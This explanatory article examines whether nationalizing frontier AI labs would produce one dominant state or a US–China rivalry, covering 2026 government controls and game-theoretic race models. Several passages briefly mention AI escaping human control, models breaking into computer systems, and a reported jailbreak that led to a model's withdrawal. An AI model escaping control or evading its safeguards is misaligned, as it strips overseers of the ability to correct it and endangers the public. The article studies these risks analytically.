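# Would nationalizing AI produce one dominant state or a rivalry between two?

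## What do nationalization, unipolarity and bipolar rivalry mean here?

A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some American writers on AI policy expect the US government to merge the country's leading developers into a single state-directed effort, or propose that it do so, much as it gathered physicists into the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb. Such a merger would end competition among the American companies. Its effect on competition with China is much harder to predict. The merged effort might pull so far ahead that no competitor remained, or it might turn a commercial contest into one between two governments.

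### State control and the merging of labs

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Nationalization usually means state ownership, as with Britain's coal mines in 1947. In the debate about AI, it means more broadly that a state takes over the decisions of its frontier labs, with or without owning them. The mildest form is soft nationalization, where the state controls the release of models, access to them or their security, while the labs stay private and separate. The most extreme form is a national project, where the state merges its frontier labs into a single AI development effort that it directs. Besides giving the state control, a merger pools the labs' chips, staff and research secrets.

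A government can gain a lot of control over AI development without merging the developers into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), makes this point in disputing the common belief that a single project is inevitable. It argues that the US government will very likely want a large role for national security reasons, but could get one through defense contracts or public-private partnerships while leaving several developers in place. So "the government is taking over AI" could mean that one developer remains or that several do.

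### Two counts that are easy to confuse

The terms unipolar and bipolar come from the study of international relations, where they describe how many great powers there are. The Cold War was bipolar because the United States and the Soviet Union could each check the other. In a bipolar AI rivalry, two states with comparable AI power compete, and each can still check the other. In a unipolar outcome, one state, or one project under it, holds power that no other state or coalition can check. This definition is stricter than the one scholars usually apply to the 1990s, which they call unipolar because the United States had no equal, even though it could not safely attack a nuclear-armed Russia.

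Unipolarity and bipolar rivalry refer to the number of states able to compete, not the number of companies. A country can dominate the world or face an equally strong rival whether it has one AI developer or ten. A government that merges its own labs reduces the number of projects inside the country but doesn't change the number of states able to compete.

| Situation | Projects in the leading state | Projects in the rival state | States able to compete |
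|---|---|---|---|
| Many labs in two countries | Several | Several | Two |
| One national project against many foreign labs | One | Several | Two |
| Two national projects | One | One | Two |
| One dominant state | One or several | None able to catch up | One |

A merger in the leading state moves the world from the first row to the second, and a matching merger abroad moves it to the third. Two states can compete in all three rows. Washington has legal authority over OpenAI but not over Moonshot, so an American merger can affect the last column only indirectly, by changing the size of the lead or what Beijing decides to do.

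The fourth row doesn't require a merger either. Forethought sees a real danger that a leading project, private or not, could automate its own research and improve so quickly that it ended up with all the power. But the note also lists ways to prevent this, such as requiring the leader to sell somewhat weaker models to its competitors.

Plans for a national project often treat the two counts as one. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "US National Project" in which the US government races to develop advanced AI and establishes unilateral control over its development worldwide. They took the scenario from writing by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and they consider it unacceptably dangerous. But they list keeping a lead over other countries, avoiding war, and turning an advantage in AI capability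 into a decisive advantage over other actors as separate difficulties. A state could keep its lead and still fail to gain a decisive advantage.

### Why the speed of progress matters

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination. A state could have such an advantage without using it. The outcome would still be unipolar, because every other state's independence would depend on that state's restraint.

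No ordinary technological lead has ever amounted to this. Bostrom and others think AI could be different because it might lead to an intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. AI systems would improve AI systems, and the improved systems would do this work better, so progress would accelerate. Takeoff duration is the time from AI that can automate AI research to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff is one where this time is short. Estimates range from weeks to decades.

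Suppose the leader automates its AI research six months before the follower. If the takeoff lasts ten years, the follower starts its own six months into the leader's, and the two states are at similar stages for most of the decade. If the takeoff lasts three months, the leader finishes three months before the follower starts.

Test scores illustrate the same point. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many standard tests (benchmarks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, the best models have gained about 14 points a year on this index. At that pace, a six-month lead equals 7 points, slightly less than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5. If progress were ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal 70 points, more than the gap of about 43 between the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra, one of the top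 models of October 2026. The tenfold figure is only an illustration, and nobody knows whether the index would mean much at such high scores, but the arithmetic shows why a lead that looks trivial in a normal industry alarms people who expect a fast takeoff.

This reasoning assumes that the lead stays fixed in months, but it can change. A clock-time lead is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current position. An idea lead is how many discoveries the leader has that the follower lacks. Suppose the leader is ten discoveries ahead. A follower that makes twenty a year needs six months to reach the leader's current position, while one whose own AI systems let it make twenty a month needs about two weeks. The takeoff speed needed to make a lead decisive therefore depends partly on whether, and how soon, the follower also speeds up.

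### Where the competitors stand in late 2026

Three American developers lead and are close together: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI division is Google DeepMind. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 169 points each on the Epoch index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 166. The strongest Chinese developers include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Zhipu AI, which trades abroad as Z.ai. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) compared models from the first three in October.

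Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the model's parameters and anyone can download and run them. The best American models are closed, and customers can use them only through the company's own service. Measurements of the gap between open and closed models therefore often serve as a convenient but slightly crude proxy for the gap between China and the United States.

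Most researchers state the gap as a length of time. They take the follower's best score today and count the days since the leader reached it. Using this method, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months.

More recent figures are mostly smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best public closed models on December 3, 2026. Kimi scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached about three months earlier, while the top model that day, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. China's best open model was therefore about three months ahead of America's on this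 measure, but both countries make open models, so "open" and "closed" can't stand in for "Chinese" and "American".

The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which matters more to a defense ministry than most other skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, was six to seven months behind closed models. It scored 160, between two OpenAI models from March and April, while the best closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, used separate tests and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

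### What the measurements miss

The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the choice of tests. In spring 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. The model was level with American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected and reported, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which covered five fields and included unpublished tests. The detailed results suggest that the unpublished tests account for some of the difference. DeepSeek's model got 90% right on a well-known public set of science questions, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 44% against 78% on an unpublished programming test.

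CAISI then combined the results into one ability score per model, using a statistical method also used in school examinations. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on θ − δ. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek's model scored 800, so the American model had roughly twelve times the odds, which is hard to reconcile with a two-month lag.

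DeepSeek's case fits a wider pattern. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and published questions end up in training data. Percentages make the gap look smaller still. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart. A small difference in score can represent months of work if the models are already close to the maximum score.

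The timing of releases adds noise to the measured lag, because a follower's lag grows by one day every day until it releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. Moonshot had offered the model through its own service since October 23, and counting from that date, China's lag was 52 days. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that on the day of that launch, Artificial Analysis scored the model above the best from OpenAI and Google and below only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so only one American company was ahead that week.

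The look-back method also has a subtler problem. It measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, whereas a clock-time lead is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if the follower advances as fast as the leader did. If the follower were short of chips, the real lead would be longer than the measured one. If it stole an American model, the real lead would be much shorter, perhaps overnight.

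The largest omission in the evidence is models that nobody outside the labs has tested. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the scores in the comparison earlier with private models, and labs certainly hold some models back. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. If American labs finish their best models three months before release and Chinese labs publish theirs at once, a measured American lead of three months is actually six. If Chinese labs hold models back for longer than American labs do, the measured lead is too large. Public data cannot show which country's labs hold models back for longer.

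Nationalization would probably make this worse. Companies release strong models because they have to keep up with competitors, and Forethought points out that a single project would lack that incentive. Two national projects could leave both governments guessing at each other's position from intelligence reports. Those conditions favor a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response.

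Those who expect a unipolar outcome think a national project would pool enough chips, talent and secrets to turn a lead of a few months into a decisive strategic advantage before any rival could respond. Others expect a bipolar rivalry because they think such a project would alarm the trailing state's government into starting its own, and that the two governments would then compete more intensely than the companies ever did.

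## How far has state control of AI gone?

Neither the United States nor China has a national AI project. Both governments have gained influence over their labs since 2023, almost entirely through soft nationalization. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argued in *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (The Cairo Review, June 2026) that the real dispute between governments and labs is over who may hold a powerful model, who may use it and who decides when to release it. A government can control all three without seizing a company.

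### Seven forms of control

The measures below run from weakest to strongest, judged by how much they let the government decide.

| Measure | What the government gains | Do the labs still compete? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Knowledge of safety tests and large computing clusters | Yes |
| Pre-release testing | Access to a model before customers get it | Yes |
| Control over release | Power to delay, restrict or withdraw a model | Yes, but the government can favor one lab |
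| Equity stakes | A share of the profits and perhaps some votes | Yes, perhaps less fiercely |
| Priority claims on chips | Power to decide whose computing comes first | Not if one lab gets most of the chips |
| Contracts that merge labs | A single research program under state direction | No |
| Ownership | The final say over everything a lab does | Only if the state keeps its labs separate |

Stronger state control doesn't always do more damage to competition. A contract could merge the labs, ending competition among them, without the state buying any shares. The joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government that Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast in 2024 would work this way. Competition can also survive outright state ownership. The Chinese state controls China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, which still compete for subscribers.

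Equity stakes reduce competition between labs less than full state ownership does. Suppose the government held 10% of each of three labs. If one lab took $1 billion in profit from another, the government would gain as much on one stake as it lost on the other, so it would have no financial reason to want them to compete. But a 10% shareholder can't order the labs to stop competing, and each lab's managers would still want to win. The US government already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel, which still competes with AMD.

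The effect of government control over chips depends on who receives them. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones. If the government used the law to get chips for military software, every lab would lose some computing capacity, but the labs would keep competing. If it sent most of the chips to one favored lab, the others could no longer train competitive models. The country would then have something close to a national project, even with the other companies still in business.

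Triolo expects the United States to strengthen its control in stages. First the government learns what the labs are doing, then it sets conditions on what they may deploy, then it draws them into classified work and directs some of their capacity. He thinks a takeover becomes a serious option only if those steps fail or a crisis hits. Several things could speed this up: a model with widely recognized dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, or a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough.

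### What the US government did in 2026

The US government began with reporting requirements in 2023, when President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but some testing continued by agreement. In 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntary evaluations, but it soon took the announcement down.

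Anthropic had brought its Claude models into classified government systems but ruled out their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly objected to these limits early in 2026. As Triolo presents the military's case, a supplier should have no veto over lawful uses of its product. The dispute didn't end Anthropic's work for the government. By June, the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, and Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency. OpenAI was expanding its own government work at the same time, so suppliers were still competing, and a government that can switch between suppliers has less need to own any of them.

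In June, the Trump administration gave pre-release testing a formal basis by issuing an executive order, a slightly modified version of a draft it had pulled back in late May. The order rejects any licensing requirement but sets up a voluntary process in which labs give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The process includes classified testing and protection for company secrets. It may not be fully voluntary in practice. Triolo cites reports that several AI executives believe officials now expect early access and regular consultation before any big launch.

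On June 12 the Commerce Department went further, using export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The dispute centered on Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic offered to the public. According to Anthropic, officials believed they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, but gave no evidence or specifics. Anthropic argued that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The models returned on July 1.

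These 19 days are the clearest American case so far of a government controlling a release. Cloud companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials seem to have improvised the decision, and Triolo concludes that nobody knew who had the authority to make it. Public reporting suggests that Amazon's cloud division, which hosts Anthropic's models, first alerted the government. Amazon also develops its own models, so this arrangement gives one AI developer some influence over whether another can sell its product.

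OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. By mid-October the administration still had not published its testing framework, so outsiders were unsure which models it covered and whether labs could share them with foreign governments.

Even so, controlling releases is a poor way to end competition. When the government withdraws a model, customers can go to another lab, and the model's developer keeps its chips and researchers. Anthropic recovered quickly, and by October its Claude Opus 5.5 was level with OpenAI's best model on Epoch AI's index.

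The idea of public equity stakes has not got as far. In early June, Trump expressed interest in the government taking shares in leading labs, but that alone gives the state no shares or votes. The government's stake in Intel is a precedent, and Triolo treats the idea as a sign that Washington increasingly regards the labs as strategic infrastructure.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

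On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the Accord is not specifically about AI far beyond human ability. He ordered federal agencies to use the term the same day.

Trump published the Accord on his social network, Truth Social: one page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

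- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure their models don't break into computer systems in unintended ways.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
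- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

None of these reports has to go to the government, so the Accord gives the state less control than a reporting rule, the weakest measure in the table. It creates no new legal requirements and sets no penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

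The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. The commitments concern safety practices and don't require anyone to share chips, staff or research. Competitors could in theory still use such meetings to slow the race between them, for example by agreeing on when to release models.

Much of the Accord came from industry. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) recounts reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg came up with the idea while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Some people familiar with the meeting said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

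People involved with the Accord disagreed about what should follow it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalizing industry self-regulation. That seems right, because the companies choose their own auditors and face no penalty for ignoring them.

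Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, which is much less of a national project than its name suggests. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission will head it. It is meant to coordinate the federal government's work on AI, and Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that it will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure. But The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not announced what powers it would have. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests closer security ties with the labs, but the Federal Trade Commission enforces antitrust law and can challenge mergers in court.

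### How China steers its labs

The Chinese government can put pressure on AI companies through the Communist Party, cybersecurity reviews, data rules and compulsory registration of models, an approach Triolo calls state steering. Because it already has so many ways to influence a lab, it has less reason to seize one. Many analysts in Washington assume that Beijing could nationalize its labs overnight, and some regard them as nationalized already. Triolo thinks the first belief is partly true but mostly misleading.

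Computing power is one of the main means of state control over AI. The agency that supervises China's centrally owned state companies has pushed them to invest more in computing power, and the country's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan provides for government purchases of computing services, leasing, and a national system to monitor and dispatch capacity. A lab that depends on this capacity has good reason to accommodate the officials who allocate it. The state gains similar influence by buying from labs. It can also shape a product by setting technical standards and requiring evaluations, without managing the company that makes it.

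This kind of steering can leave competition intact, because labs can compete for state contracts and computing time as they do for private customers. It would be incompatible with competition if officials consistently gave one lab the chips that all of them needed.

Triolo thinks Beijing may avoid seizing AI labs mainly because doing so could ruin them. Chinese labs rely on talented young engineers, entrepreneurs' hopes of getting rich, open research networks and customers at home and abroad. If a nationalized lab lost its best researchers or had to answer mainly to bureaucrats, it could fall behind even with privileged access to state chips. He sees evidence that Beijing knows this in policy documents that stress pay reform, recruitment, movement of staff between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms. A 2025 law also reaffirmed the place of private business in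 the Chinese economy.

Beijing's past conduct is better evidence than the law, which the Party can change or ignore. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a giant payments company, days before trading was due to start. They then made the company restructure, and got what they wanted without nationalizing it. Triolo expects them to do much the same with AI.

He does name conditions under which Beijing might take harder measures:

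- A lab becomes indispensable and resists official guidance.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
- War, a crisis over Taiwan or sanctions threaten China's access to computing power.
- American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms with different priorities.
- Chinese labs move too much of their computing beyond the state's control, for example to foreign data centers.

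Even then, he expects Beijing to start with tighter licensing, mandatory government access and direct instructions, and to formally nationalize the labs only if those measures failed. China may therefore be further from owning its labs than many Americans assume, though it may be closer than the United States to directing their work.

Triolo finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, are deeply involved in their country's military industry. But China keeps much of its military work secret, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that they aren't.

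### The argument over public ownership

Full public ownership is a minor part of American political debate. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. Triolo reads this as early contingency planning rather than immediate policy.

The case for public ownership is mostly about accountability. Anthropic chose for itself who could use Mythos. If a product is too dangerous for general release, it is hard to explain why a company's executives should decide who gets it. The other argument is that under private ownership, shareholders collect the profits while everyone bears the risk. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked stock-market prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

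Opponents of nationalization can argue that, in the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic could refuse to assist mass surveillance because the state didn't own it. At a state-owned lab, the job of stopping such a program would fall to Congress and the courts, which might not learn of it for years. Supporters of public ownership would reply that elected officials should set the limits on surveillance, and that a company's principles can change with its management.

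Nationalizing AI companies in the United States would face large practical obstacles. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Anthropic's prospectus values the company at $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Buying both at those valuations would cost about $3.4 trillion, or about half of annual federal spending. A president probably also couldn't act alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized it. And AI researchers could resign after a takeover as easily as they could in China.

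The accountability argument supports public control over releases more strongly than it supports public ownership. Washington showed in June that it could pull a model from the market without owning any part of the company. Ownership would also give the government a claim on the profits and direct control of research, but it would cost much more. Triolo thinks the United States is more likely to end up with something like the defense industry, where companies stay private but hold security clearances, depend on the government and give it priority in a crisis.

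### Are the labs still competing?

In the United States, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still train and sell rival models, with separate staff and secrets. On the day its president signed the Accord, OpenAI launched a broad set of products, including a new personal assistant. Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors.

Chinese labs seem to be competing too. In October, months after Triolo wrote, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Zhipu were offering rival models. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are still open-weight, and a government that had gathered its best AI into a secret national project would hardly let foreigners download it. These releases are consistent with the state guiding AI companies without taking them over, but they don't show how much the companies depend on state computing power or whether a separate secret program exists.

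Washington has gone as far as controlling AI releases, and Beijing also helps allocate chips, but neither government is known to have merged its leading labs. There is therefore no direct evidence yet of how a merger would affect competition between the two countries.

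## Would merging labs end the race or move it abroad?

Researchers have had no merger to observe, so they have studied the question with mathematical models of technology races and, more recently, an experiment. In most of the models, a race is safer with fewer competitors and more dangerous when each has more to lose from another's victory. A national project could have both effects by leaving fewer competitors, each with more to lose.

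### Why competitors cut safety work

Safety work takes time, staff and chips that a lab could otherwise use to make its models more capable. Suppose a lab holds back a model for two months to check that it won't escape human control. Only that lab loses customers and perhaps its lead by waiting, but its competitors also benefit from the lower risk of catastrophe, even if they didn't wait. If one of them releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the delay may have achieved very little.

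At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes this exchange as a sign that each firm would rather slow down, but only if its rivals do the same. Governments could reason the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

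### A race between n teams

Much of the later work builds on a model from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reduced an AI race to four rules:

1. There are n teams. Each has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. If the team wins, s is the probability that its AI works safely and 1 − s the probability that it causes a disaster.
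3. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s. The highest score wins.
4. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely.

Enmity, e, measures how much worse a team finds a rival's victory than its own, on a scale where 1 means as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 0.4 means that a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*). The maximum µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. With µ = 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the difference between the least and most capable teams possible.

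The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the result depends on the team in second place. Suppose the leader has a capability lead of Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the second team must set its safety slightly more than Δ below the leader's, so its chance of winning without a disaster is about s − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected utility is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is better only if s − Δ is larger than (1 − e)s, or equivalently if s is larger than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, the highest safety level at which the second team has no reason to overtake, or full safety if Δ/e is 1 or more.

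With an enmity of 0.4 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75%. If the gap widens to 0.4, the leader can take full safety precautions. With an enmity of 1, that gap still leaves a 60% risk.

Since capabilities are random, so is the gap. Averaging over all possible gaps, with µ = 1, gives the expected risk of disaster:

1 − [1 − (1 − e)^(n+1)] / [(n + 1)e]

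This matches the original paper's formula for µ = 1. For two teams it simplifies to e − e²/3.

If five labs compete with an enmity of 0.4, the risk of disaster is about 60%. If mergers leave two state projects with the same enmity, the risk falls to about 35%. The average gap between the best and second-best of n teams is 1/(n + 1), so going from five teams to two doubles it from 1/6 to 1/3, and the leader can be more cautious and still win. But a government may fear a rival government's victory more than one company fears another's. If each state considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, enmity is 1 and the risk is about 67%, higher than with five labs. Merging reduces the risk only if enmity between the two states stays below about 0.84.

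The percentages illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. Nobody has measured the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic, or between Washington and Beijing. The model also leaves out enmity above 1, the attitude behind the Cold War slogan "better dead than red".

### How far the break-even point can be trusted

The figure of 0.84 depends on what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know even that. Their formulas, again with µ = 1, give these risks:

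| Competitors | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five labs, enmity 0.4 | 50% | 68% | 60% |
| Two state projects, enmity 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| Two state projects, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

If the level of enmity stays the same, merging lowers the risk in all three columns. Two completely hostile states are clearly more dangerous than five labs only if everyone knows everyone's capability. If each knows only its own, the two states are very slightly safer. The model therefore supports the claim that hostility can cancel the benefit of merging more firmly than the claim that hostility can make two states more dangerous than five labs.

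The model also gives every team the same enmity toward every other, which is hardly realistic with labs in two countries. If enmities differ, the leader must divide its lead over each competitor by the enmity between them (Δ/e) and set its safety to the lowest result. Suppose an American lab leads another American lab by 0.02, with enmity of 0.4, and a Chinese lab by 0.3, with enmity of 0.6. The American competitor limits the leader's safety to 0.05, while the Chinese lab alone would allow 0.5. Merging the two American labs therefore raises safety from 0.05 to 0.5. Even if the merger pushed Chinese enmity up to 1, safety would still be 0.3.

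The result changes if the American leader is well ahead at home. With a domestic gap of 0.2, the domestic and Chinese rivals each limit its safety to 0.5. A merger would not improve safety if Chinese enmity stayed the same, and would lower it to 0.3 if enmity rose to 1. The earlier case, with the smaller domestic gap, is closer to the near-tie between Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026. On this reasoning, a merger improves safety most when a country's top labs are nearly tied and the foreign rival is some way behind.

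Forethought similarly concludes, without a formal model, that the United States has less reason to race when its lead is bigger. Speeding up early could therefore let it go more slowly later, when AI is most dangerous. But Forethought also points out that a government that had merged its labs to beat China might find it politically harder to slow down then, even with a larger lead. A leader in the model always uses a bigger lead to improve safety, but a real government might use it to pull further ahead.

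### Fewer competitors in newer models

In the Oxford model, a team's resources are fixed and it chooses only its safety level. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

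Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can lower the risk because firms can put resources into safety as well as speed. That favors merging, since a merged project has both fewer competitors and more resources. But the argument depends on the industry's total resources staying the same, and they would grow if a rival government responded to an American merger by spending more.

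The same model also supports a different kind of state project, one that adds a competitor instead of removing some through a merger. A public developer that put safety ahead of speed could compete with the private firms and lead them to be more careful.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the takeoff from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, while safety research always gets 5%. A catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of all of them. The labs compete for a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it. A lab that speeds up keeps all of that advantage but bears only part of the added danger.

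| Situation | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, common speed rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, common speed rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting risk is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. Comparing the rows is more informative than any single figure. Going from three labs to two cuts the risk by 22 percentage points, while a rule that binds all three labs without merging any cuts it by 69.

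In Gan's comparison, however, going from three labs to two is more like closing one than merging two, because each remaining lab's computing power stays the same. A merger would combine the labs' chips, and the larger project might move faster.

In Gan's model, as in the Oxford model, a fiercer contest can cancel the benefit of having fewer competitors. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the accumulated danger by at least a minimum percentage, called the hurdle. For N labs the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The hurdle is 8.3% a month for three labs and 5% for two. At the baseline value of κ, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. If a merger left two competitors and a one-year head start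 instead multiplied the odds by about 4.7, the hurdle would return to 8.3% and the race would be as dangerous as before. Gan had commercial labs in mind, so applying the formula to two states is speculative.

### Whether two competitors can hold back

In both models, the competitors choose only once, but two governments could watch each other for years and adjust. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their development speed at any time, and suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety knowledge improves at a steady speed g, where 1 is the fastest that either firm can develop AI. A disaster that ends both firms' profits is possible only when the more capable firm exceeds the level that safety knowledge can handle. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, with the leader waiting for safety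 knowledge and its rival to catch up.

Their choice depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. There are two thresholds for the rate of disaster:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing can't last, because either firm would do better by racing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing can last, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.
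- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last, but racing regardless of the situation can't.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. β is the closest thing to enmity in this model. If it rises to 1.5 and the disaster rate is constant above the safe level, the lower threshold falls to 0.25 while the upper one stays at 1. Each firm now gains less from a race that both run, so they can sustain restraint at lower levels of danger. Raising β therefore widens the range in which the outcome depends on expectations, whereas greater enmity always adds risk in the Oxford model.

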